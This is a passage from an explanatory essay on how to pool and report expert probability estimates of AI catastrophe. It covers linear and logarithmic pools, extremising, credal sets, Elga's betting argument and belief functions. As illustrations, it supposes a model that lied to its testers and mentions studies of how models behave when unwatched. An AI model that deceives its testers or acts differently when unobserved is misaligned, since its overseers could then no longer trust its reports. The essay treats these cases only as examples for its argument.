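Suppose the sceptics lowered their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%. The linear pool would hardly change, going from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall tenfold, from 1.7% to 0.17%. Even if the sceptics had good reasons for the change, the linear pool would barely reflect them.

But the geometric mean gives a careless answer the same influence. If ten people say 20% and one says one in a trillion, the linear pool is 18.2% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.2%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are, and some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave zero for extinction from AI. The median ignores how extreme such answers are, so it suits a panel where the analyst suspects typing errors or bravado.

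The linear pool is defensible when the estimates come from rival accounts of the world and the decision-maker thinks one of them is right. Someone who gives the concerned group's and the sceptics' accounts a 50% chance each should put the risk at 10.1%, for the same reason that the ordinary mean was the right summary of Bates's simulated worlds. The geometric mean of odds suits cases where everyone has the same evidence and each person misreads it by some factor.

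The choice of pooling method can also depend on which kind of error does the most harm. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a proof by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that every proper scoring rule has a matching pool, which guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert picked at random. The linear pool matches the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds matches the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of the two groups' odds (1.7%) beats a random pick by 0.095 on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The linear pool (10.1%) beats it by 1.87 if the catastrophe happens and by only 0.006 if it doesn't.

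### Three properties that no formula combines

Statisticians have also compared pools by the properties a good one should have. One is respect for unanimity. If everyone holds the same probabilities, the pool should return them. Another is marginalisation, which means that merging two outcomes before pooling gives the same answer as merging them afterwards. A third is external Bayesianity, which means that when everyone agrees on the strength of new evidence, updating each person's probabilities before pooling gives the same answer as updating the pooled ones afterwards.

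The logarithmic pool extends the geometric mean of odds to more than two outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This method fails marginalisation, which means that the pooled probability of an event can depend on how the event is divided into outcomes. For example, if two experts agree that catastrophe is 20% likely but disagree about how likely each form of it is, pooling the forms separately and adding the results gives a total below 20%.

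| | Extinction | Collapse without extinction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Expert B | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.5% | 6.5% | 87% |

Both experts put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. The linear pool also gives 20%, but the logarithmic pool gives 13%. If the organiser had asked about catastrophe only as a single outcome, the logarithmic pool would have given 20% too. An organiser who uses the logarithmic pool can therefore change the overall probability of catastrophe by splitting catastrophe into two outcomes.

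The linear pool gives different answers depending on whether the analyst averages the estimates before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose researchers find something that both groups consider ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. The sceptics go from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to 71%, so the new average is 36%. If the analyst instead updates the old average of 10.1%, the answer is 53%. The two differ because the concerned group expected such a finding more than the sceptics did, so a mixture of the two accounts should now give more weight to the concerned group, but the linear pool keeps the weights fixed. The geometric mean of odds goes from 1.7% to 14.8% in either order.

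Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that if the result depends on whether evidence arrives before or after the estimates are averaged, someone who controls a piece of evidence can influence the result by choosing when to release it. In the example, a lobbyist who wanted a high number would wait until the panel had published its average.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
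|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes |
| Marginalisation | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes |

Christian Genest proved in 1984 that the only pools with all three properties are those that copy a single member. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) explains this result in plain terms. When a question has at least three possible outcomes, the linear pools are the only ones that preserve unanimous agreement and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) shows that, under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Dietrich and List do not find those conditions compelling in themselves, and without them there are other externally Bayesian pools, whose weights vary with the members'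 opinions.

These theorems constrain a pool less than they seem to. A single yes-or-no question has no outcomes to merge, so the weakness of the geometric mean of odds appears only when somebody subdivides the question. Marginalisation may not be desirable either. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If a professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, that is evidence about how much to trust their answer on where Nixon lives. A pool that uses only the answers about where he lives ignores that evidence.

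Judging pools this way also faces a more basic objection, which is that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief and so need not behave like one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley criticised the practice, as did Genest and Zidek, whose *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) surveyed the early literature. The objection is fair when the pool summarises a survey. It is less persuasive when a government intends to act on the pooled number and revise it as evidence comes in, because the government is then using the number as its own belief.

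### Pooling premises, and trusting experts on their own topics

Analysts who break a risk into premises, as Carlsmith did, face a related problem. Suppose one expert gives the first premise a probability of 90% and the second 10% if the first is true, while another expert gives 10% and 90%. Both put the whole argument at 9%. If the analyst averages the experts' probabilities for each premise and then multiplies, the result is 50% × 50%, or 25%. Using the geometric mean of odds for each premise also gives 25%. Pennock and Wellman prove that almost no formula can combine each conditional probability separately and still depend only on the experts' overall beliefs. The analyst should instead pool the experts' probabilities for the whole argument.

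Dietrich and List point out that a linear pool must give each person the same weight on every event to ensure that its probabilities add up to 100%. It therefore can't give experts extra weight on the outcomes they know best. Suppose that in the table above A specialises in extinction and B in collapse. Taking 18% for extinction from A, 18% for collapse from B and the agreed 80% for neither gives a total of 116%.

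Members who know the formula can also game it. Under the geometric mean of odds, a concerned forecaster who wanted a pooled estimate of 20%, and who expected a single opponent to report 0.12%, could report 98%. Under the linear pool, reporting 39.9% would be enough. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that, among externally Bayesian pools that are continuous and respect unanimity, only a pool that copies a single expert is proof against such misreporting, as the paper defines it.

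### Evidence that people share

On a single yes-or-no question, all these pools give a result somewhere between the lowest and the highest answer, unless the analyst extremises. Sometimes the right answer is outside that range. Suppose two analysts start from a shared prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. One studies how well laboratories protect their models and arrives at 20%. The other studies how models behave when nobody is watching and arrives at 5%. The first analyst's evidence multiplied the odds by 24.75, and the second's by 5.21. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, given whether or not the catastrophe is coming, somebody who had both should multiply by both:

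1/99 × 24.75 × 5.21 = 1.30

That is a probability of 57%, above both estimates. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. In terms of odds, the formula for two people is o₁ × o₂ / o₀.

The combined estimate depends on how much evidence the analysts share and where they started. If the first analyst already has all of the second analyst's evidence, the second opinion adds nothing and the answer is 20%. If both have the same evidence and disagree only about what it implies, the geometric mean of odds gives 10%. If their evidence is separate but they started from 50% instead of 1%, the evidence lowered both estimates, and together they should reach 1.3%. The same two estimates can therefore justify anything from 1.3% to 57%, so an organiser who records each person's evidence should record their starting point too.

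Multiplicative pooling does not suit the concerned and sceptical groups, because they had spent eight weeks sharing their evidence and had no common prior. If one is assumed anyway, the result depends heavily on its value. A prior of 0.1% gives a joint probability of 23%, 1% gives 2.9%, and 10% gives 0.27%.

Overlap also means that a large panel may contain less information than its size suggests. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) analyses how many independent experts a group of dependent ones is equivalent to. In the simplest case, if m people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 22 is equivalent to fewer than two independent people. The errors of people who read the same forums and cite the same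 few reports could easily be that correlated, although nobody has measured this for extinction risk.

In principle, a decision-maker could treat the experts' answers as data. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) describes this "supra-Bayesian" approach, in which an observer starts with a prior and estimates how likely the experts would be to give these answers if the claim were true and if it were false. For AI risk, the minister would have to judge how likely the experts would be to split between 20% and 0.12% if catastrophe were coming and if it were not. If the split is equally likely in both cases, it is not evidence either way, and the minister should keep their prior. Dietrich and List consider the approach very natural for a committed Bayesian, but doubt that anyone could supply the model it needs.

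### How the formulas have performed

Almost any method of pooling forecasts is more accurate than picking one forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That improvement is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extending the trend.

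In tests that compare formulas, the geometric mean of odds has a modest lead. Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median, and extremising improved it further. In an older experiment, David Seaver had eleven groups of four people answer trivia questions and found little difference between the formulas, but the answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the formulas nearly agree.

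The forecasting site Metaculus provides a larger test. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for five ways of pooling the forecasts on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions.

| Pool | Everyone's forecast counts equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Same, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
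| Same, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped the linear pool twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds did. The last row looks best partly because 36% was the share of these questions that turned out "yes", which nobody knew in advance. The test also covered only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it provides little evidence about how to pool 20% with 0.12%, the kind of case where the formulas' results differ most.

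### When extremising helps

Extremising, which means pushing the average forecast away from the prior, works when that average is too close to the prior. This happens when each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays near the prior, although the group as a whole knows more than any member. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which includes Neyman's work with Roughgarden, provides a theoretical case for the correction. If each additional expert's evidence adds less than the last, extremising the average gives a better worst-case guarantee than any method that ignores the prior.

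The prior determines which direction is "more extreme". Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, consider people who share a prior of 70% and whose average falls to 60% after they see their evidence. The evidence lowered the average, but extremising away from 50% raises it. They suggest asking each person to predict the average of everyone else's forecasts. In their model, someone with no private evidence expects that average to equal their own forecast, so the analyst can fit a line relating people's predictions to their own forecasts and take the prior to be the point where the two are equal. The organisers of the 2022 tournament already asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, so the method would add little work there.

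A pooled estimate of 1.7% for extinction from AI is far below one half but may be above the forecasters' prior. Extremising would raise the estimate if the starting point is how rarely species as widespread as humans die out in a given century, and lower it if the starting point is even odds. The two camps disagree about which outcome is the default, so choosing a starting point reintroduces their dispute.

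The evidence for extremising is also less consistent than the theory suggests. In the data that Satopää and colleagues used, the best power could have been anywhere from 1.16 to 3.92. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review research in which experts needed less extremising than non-experts, and medians needed less than averages. They then calculated which power would have given the best score for each of about 30,000 individual forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment from a European Central Bank survey. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so most of the inflation and unemployment forecasts should have been less extreme. Metaculus forecasters as a group were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years would have overshot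 in the later ones.

### Weights without a track record

If weights matter more than formulas, it makes sense to weight people by accuracy. Cooke's model does this with seed questions, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) includes a theory of how to learn the weights as results arrive. Both require resolved questions that test the relevant skill. The tournament's short-term scores had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, so weights based on those scores would barely change the pooled estimate.

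Weighting the AI experts by their reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted the other participants' forecasts, would bring their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But the sample is tiny, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting colleagues' forecasts in 2022 is related to accuracy about 2100.

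Small changes in weight can have large effects. If the concerned group gets twice the sceptics' weight, the linear pool is 13.4%, and if the sceptics get twice the concerned group's weight, it is 6.7%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.0% and 0.7% in the same two cases. Equal weights per person are not neutral either, because the result then depends on how many people from each group were invited. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction from AI. Weighting the two groups' medians by headcount and pooling them with the geometric mean of odds gives 0.64%. With the headcounts reversed, the result would have been 1.8%.

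### Whether to move towards a peer

Philosophers have also asked how a forecaster should respond on learning that someone equally well informed and clever disagrees. In an example by David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, and neither has any special reason to suspect the other of a mistake tonight. Most people feel that both should become much less confident. Conciliationists conclude that people should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees, and on the strictest version they should give it as much weight as their own.

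Defenders of standing firm, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that what you should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If one friend added correctly and the other didn't, the first friend's answer is better justified, even after they learn that they disagree. Critics also argue that, by conciliationism's own standard, its supporters should lose confidence in it because able philosophers reject it.

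The bill is an easy case because the friends agree on arithmetic and have a shared history of getting it right. Adam Elga, who defends giving peers equal weight, argues that disputes such as the one over abortion are different because the two sides also disagree about many connected questions, so neither has grounds to regard the other as equally likely to be right. The dispute about AI looks more like the one over abortion. Sceptics do not regard the concerned group as peers on this subject if they think its members trust elaborate theories too much, misjudge how fast the world changes and put the burden of proof in the wrong place. But this reasoning can let each side dismiss the other simply for disagreeing. It is fairer to ask whom you would have trusted before you knew what either side would conclude, though people who have argued for years may be unable to recover that view.

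Even a convinced conciliationist need not average the estimates. If two doctors with separate test results are both 90% sure of a diagnosis, each should become more confident on hearing from the other, but averaging would leave both at 90%. How far someone has moved also depends on the scale used to measure it. During the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the concerned group closed a fifth of the original gap and the sceptics less than a thousandth of it. In logarithms of odds, the concerned group closed about 5% and the sceptics about 3%. The sceptics therefore look much more stubborn than the concerned group only when movement is measured in percentage points.

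The argument for standing firm may justify each camp of forecasters in keeping its own estimate, but an outsider such as a minister can't use it to tell which camp has read the evidence correctly. An outsider therefore has more reason than either camp to give weight to both estimates.

### Publishing the camps separately

A decision-maker can give weight to both camps without merging their estimates. A pooled estimate of 10.1% describes neither the sceptics nor the concerned group, and readers would take it to mean that experts think the risk is about one in ten. The pooled figure also hides how the experts would respond to new evidence. If everyone on a panel thought the risk was 10.1%, the tenfold evidence described earlier would raise all their estimates to 53%. With the actual groups, it would raise the sceptics' estimate to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%, so a government that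 had planned around a consensus would still face disagreement among the experts.

Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members use only when they speak for the group, from a consensus, which they adopt as their own belief. A formula applied to these two groups can produce only a compromise. A compromise can be useful, for example when a budget model requires a single input, as long as the report names the formula and shows the result a different formula would have given.

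The main result should be each camp's median and the range of the middle half of its answers, with the number of people in each camp and a chart of every answer. The chart needs a logarithmic scale, because 0.12% and 0.0012% would both look like zero on an ordinary one, and a separate column for answers of exactly zero. The organiser should define the camps by a characteristic such as profession or how the panel recruited its members, rather than by their answers, because sorting people into high and low estimates will always produce two camps, even when the answers are evenly spread.

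## Stating ranges and ignorance instead of one probability

A panel that publishes its camps' estimates separately reports a range because its members disagree, but a single adviser may also prefer to give a range. The adviser might say the probability of an AI catastrophe is "between 1% and 20%" and decline to be more exact. If an expert predicts between 400 and 4,000 ransomware attacks, somebody can later check the prediction by counting them. Nobody can check a range of probabilities that way, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, so the minister has to ask what the adviser means by the range.

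### What "between 1% and 20%" can mean

The adviser may mean that most informed people's estimates lie between 1% and 20%. The adviser's own estimate could then be 2%.

The range may instead be a forecast of what the adviser will believe later, such as after another year of research. In that case, the adviser's estimate today should be the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. An adviser who sees a 60% chance of ending up at 1% and a 40% chance of ending up at 20% should say 8.6% now.

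The adviser may instead have an exact credence without knowing exactly what it is. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this the "black box" reading. On this reading, the numbers from 1% to 20% are rival guesses at that credence, and an adviser who has to act should pick the best guess and stick to it.

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, argued that the evidence sometimes justifies no exact credence. An adviser in this state may use any probability from, say, 1% to 20%, but none of them is the adviser's real opinion. The permissible probabilities form a credal set. Levi thought that people often confuse this state with having an exact credence but being unable to state it precisely. More introspection would not help an adviser whose evidence justifies no exact credence, and Levi thought that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes be in this state.

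Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest explaining such ranges by comparing them to coin tosses. An assessor who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50% thinks this is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss. The comparison makes the limits easier to picture, but the minister still has to ask which of these meanings the assessor intends.

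### Credal sets

A credal set is like a committee inside one person's head. Each member has an exact and coherent set of probabilities, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. The person's range for an event runs from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest. When evidence arrives, every member updates their probabilities by the ordinary rules.

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field of imprecise probabilities its name, considered lack of information the most important reason to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with two coins. You have seen one tossed a hundred times, and about half the tosses came up heads. You know nothing about the other. If you had to give each coin a single probability of heads, you would probably say 50% for both. A credal set lets you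 say 50% for the tested coin and the whole range from 0% to 100% for the other.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how much a new toss changes your probability. If you start by treating every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely, one head raises your probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. For the tested coin, one more head raises it only to about 50.5%. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify preferring a bet on the tested coin, as many people do.

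In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A credal set allows both choices by giving red a probability of one third and blue anything from zero to two thirds. People disagree about whether these choices are wise. Those who make them may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more about the mixture than they do.

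A credal set can also preserve agreement that averaging loses. Suppose one camp gives each of two disasters a probability of one third, the other gives each two thirds, and both think the disasters are independent. Averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each disaster but 27.8% for both together, instead of the 25% that independence would require. The average therefore treats the disasters as linked, although neither camp thinks they are. A set that contains only the two camps' opinions avoids this problem, but Levi's version does not, because it also includes every weighted average of the permissible opinions.

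Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can justify a wide range even when there is plenty of evidence, so the width of the range doesn't measure ignorance. The concerned and sceptical groups were still far apart after eight weeks of sharing their evidence.

An adviser who claims total ignorance also has trouble learning from evidence. However strong the evidence is, a range from 0% to 100% includes starting probabilities extreme enough to outweigh it, so the range doesn't change. Walley's solution was to start with a slightly narrower range. If the range is 1% to 99%, evidence that is a thousand times as likely in a safe world as in one headed for catastrophe lowers the top of the range to 9%.

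### When learning widens the range

When a person uses a credal set, making an observation can widen their range of probabilities whatever the result. Mathematicians call this dilation, and the philosopher Roger White drew attention to it in 2010 with a puzzle about a coin.

Suppose an employee of an AI laboratory knows whether an unreleased model lied to its testers. You have no idea, so you put the probability that it lied at anywhere from 0% to 100%. The employee paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, writes the true answer ("it lied" or "it didn't") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses the coin. Before you look, your probability for heads is exactly 50%.

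The coin lands with "it lied" showing. This side is heads if the model lied and tails if it didn't, so your probability for heads should now equal your probability that the model lied, which is anything from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the other side had landed face up, so you knew before looking that your exact 50% would widen to that range.

White objected that if you know what you will believe in a moment, you should believe it already. Defenders of credal sets reply that no member of the committee has made a mistake. A member who is 90% sure the model lied goes to 90% for heads if "it lied" is showing and to 10% if "it didn't" is showing, which averages to 50%. The committee's range is the same whichever side is showing, but the members at the top in one case are at the bottom in the other. This is a sound defence of the set as a model of belief, but it is less help to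 a minister who receives only the two ends of the range, which don't show how the members would respond to evidence.

Ranges can also widen for more ordinary reasons. The tenfold evidence in the previous section would widen a range from the sceptics' estimate to the concerned group's, but equally strong evidence in the other direction would narrow it.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against ranges is about the decisions people make with them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, thinks that a perfectly rational person would never give a range as a probability, even when a range seems natural. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and someone has to say how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. A range such as 10% to 80% seems a natural answer.

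Suppose someone has this range for rain tomorrow, cares only about money, and knows that they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 whether or not it rains. If the probability of rain is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars. Bet A is therefore worth taking if p is below 60%, and bet B if p is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so a person who assigns a single probability to rain always takes at least one bet.

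With a probability range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Levi's and Walley's rules allow a person to refuse a bet that has an expected loss at some probabilities in the range, so the person may refuse both bets and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. A ministry could make the same mistake by rejecting, at separate meetings, one programme that helps if AI is dangerous and another that helps if it is safe, when the two together would be sure to do some good.

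Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to them, and evidence too thin to support an exact probability should not support an exact price either. Refusing bet A could narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, but then their opinion about the weather would change without any new evidence about it. A rule against refusing both bets would require someone who had refused bet A to take bet B but leave bet B optional for everyone else, although its payoffs are the same for all of them.

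Several philosophers replied that Elga had missed a rule that works. Under maximin, a person judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range. Mahtani (2016) goes through the calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. A person offered only one of the bets refuses it, because its lowest expected value is negative. But a person who knows that both are coming can work out how they will respond to bet B before deciding on bet A. If they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while holding only bet A risks an expected loss of $5. If they refuse bet A, they will refuse bet B too. They are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing at the start, so they accept both bets.

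In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded the point but added that a person who follows maximin will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. If a bet on the painted coin wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails, its expected value is 50 cents before you look at the coin. After you look, its lowest expected value is a loss of $10 whichever side is showing, so under maximin you would refuse it. You would therefore pay up to 50 cents to place the bet without looking.

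Mahtani makes a different objection to the reply. The reply works only if people can predict how they will respond to bet B, and Mahtani argues that people with ranges will bet in unstable ways that they can't predict. Bradley and Steele (2014) defend ranges in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* and argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Even if no decision rule for ranges worked, that would not show that the evidence supports an exact number. People who can't rank two careers face similar trouble when they make a series of choices.

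Elga's argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because it does not require everyone to have the same probability. One adviser at 0.12% and another at 20% can both be rational, and a panel can publish both numbers. The argument matters for whoever acts on the range, because a government that considers its options one at a time, and rejects each because it looks bad at some permissible probability, can end up with a worse result than one it could have guaranteed.

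### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts about their evidence as well as their probability. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s. In it, "belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

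Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- **Belief** is 1/6, because you know of one star.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because only two faces definitely have no star.
- **Probability**, if you assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, is 1/3.

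The gap between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, represents ignorance. An expert's position can be written as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance, which add up to 100%. To get a probability from the triplet, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the certainty for by the sum of the certainty for and against.

Lohn uses the same conversion to show how two groups could give very different probabilities of catastrophe and still hold the same belief in it. The example takes its probabilities from the start of the 2023 collaboration, when the sceptical group gave 0.1% and the concerned group gave 25%.

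| | Certainty for (belief) | Certainty against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In these invented triplets, both groups give the same weight to the case for catastrophe. The sceptics also see a substantial case against it, while the concerned group sees almost none and considers nearly everything unknown. Someone trying to bring them together should therefore examine the sceptics' case against catastrophe instead of arguing about how an AI might seize power.

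Nobody asked the groups these questions, and Lohn presents the table's last two rows only as a mathematical possibility. The reasons the groups gave suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

The conversion to a probability is fragile too, and the triplet alone doesn't determine the result. The concerned group's 25% is a ratio of two tiny numbers, and it would fall to 14% if the group's certainty against catastrophe doubled from 0.15% to 0.3%. Philippe Smets, another theorist of belief functions, instead divided the ignorance equally between the outcomes. His method converts the same two triplets to 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, so a 250-fold disagreement becomes a twofold one.

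### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign 15% and 20% of their belief to catastrophe and all the rest to safety. Multiplying their answers gives four combinations. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. They contradict each other in the other two combinations, which have a total weight of 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29.

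Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. No ignorance is left, so plausibility is also 4.2%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the contradictions as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%.

The results change again if the rest of each expert's answer is ignorance, or if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of their weight to ignorance.

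| Rest of each expert's answer | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty against, 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

The 4.2% also depends on the assumption that both experts started at 50%. When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as multiplying their odds, which is the multiplicative pool of the previous section with that starting point. If both experts had started at 1% and their evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be 81%.

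For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn instead recommends a version of the logarithmic pool, citing its external Bayesianity. Lohn takes this to mean that the order in which the analyst combines the experts doesn't matter, but the term means that updating each expert's probabilities on new evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence in these ways can produce paradoxical results. In the most famous example, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so under Dempster's rule the patient certainly has one, even though both thought it very unlikely.

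The paradox comes more from the doctors' zeros than from Dempster's rule. Each doctor has ruled out the other's diagnosis, and if both are right, only a tumour is left. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion, 1% for a tumour and 5% for ignorance. Yager's rule avoids the paradox even with the zeros, because it assigns almost all the weight to ignorance. Anyone who uses Dempster's rule on forecasts of AI catastrophe should therefore be wary of experts who give any outcome exactly zero.

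### Pearl's objections

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a more basic criticism in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), which interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim rather than the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty. The probability that it must be faulty, because nothing else could explain the failure, may be much lower, and the engineer could make bad repairs by relying on it. Likewise, a busy minister could easily misread a 3% belief in catastrophe as a 3% chance of catastrophe.

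Belief functions also can't express some ordinary states of partial knowledge. Suppose you know only that exactly one of three outcomes will happen and that none is more than 50% likely. Each outcome should then have a belief of zero and a plausibility of 50%. For one outcome to have a plausibility of 50%, half the weight must lie on "one of the other two". The same is true for each outcome, so the weights would have to add up to 150% instead of 100%. A credal set can represent this state by including every probability distribution in which no outcome exceeds 50%.

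Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions offer a rich language for describing evidence. In the next sentence of the same abstract, Pearl adds that the methods for turning this evidence into decisions can't use that richness. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, a reply to the theory's defenders, Pearl points out that people have to convert belief functions into ordinary probabilities before they act, and asks what they gain by keeping the extra detail until then.

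A government would also have trouble finding people to check such calculations. Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 publications for *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* and found that probability still dominates risk assessment. They consider evidence-based methods well suited to missing knowledge, but found that many fields have made little practical use of alternatives to probability.

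These objections apply mainly to the calculations and weaken Lohn's practical advice much less. Lohn recommends still asking for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An organiser can ask both extra questions without using Dempster's rule, and print the answers beside the probability.

### Likelihood and confidence

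A simpler method is to give a single probability and describe the evidence behind it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses two separate scales. The likelihood scale expresses probabilities in words, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is.

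The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser also want intelligence agencies to separate probability from confidence. In 2011, American officials gave President Obama estimates from about 30% or 40% up to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts can always condense such a range into a single probability when a decision has to be made now. That is the standard Bayesian view, and Levi would reject it. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to describe their confidence separately, by stating how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much new information might change the estimate.

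How much an estimate might change with more evidence matters most to someone who can delay a decision. Suppose two advisers each tell a minister that releasing a model carries a 5% risk. One expects another six months of testing to barely change that estimate. The other sees an 80% chance that the tests will lower it to 1% and a 20% chance that they will raise it to 21%, which also averages to 5%. This difference doesn't matter if the minister must decide today, but if the release can wait, only the second adviser has given a reason to run the tests.

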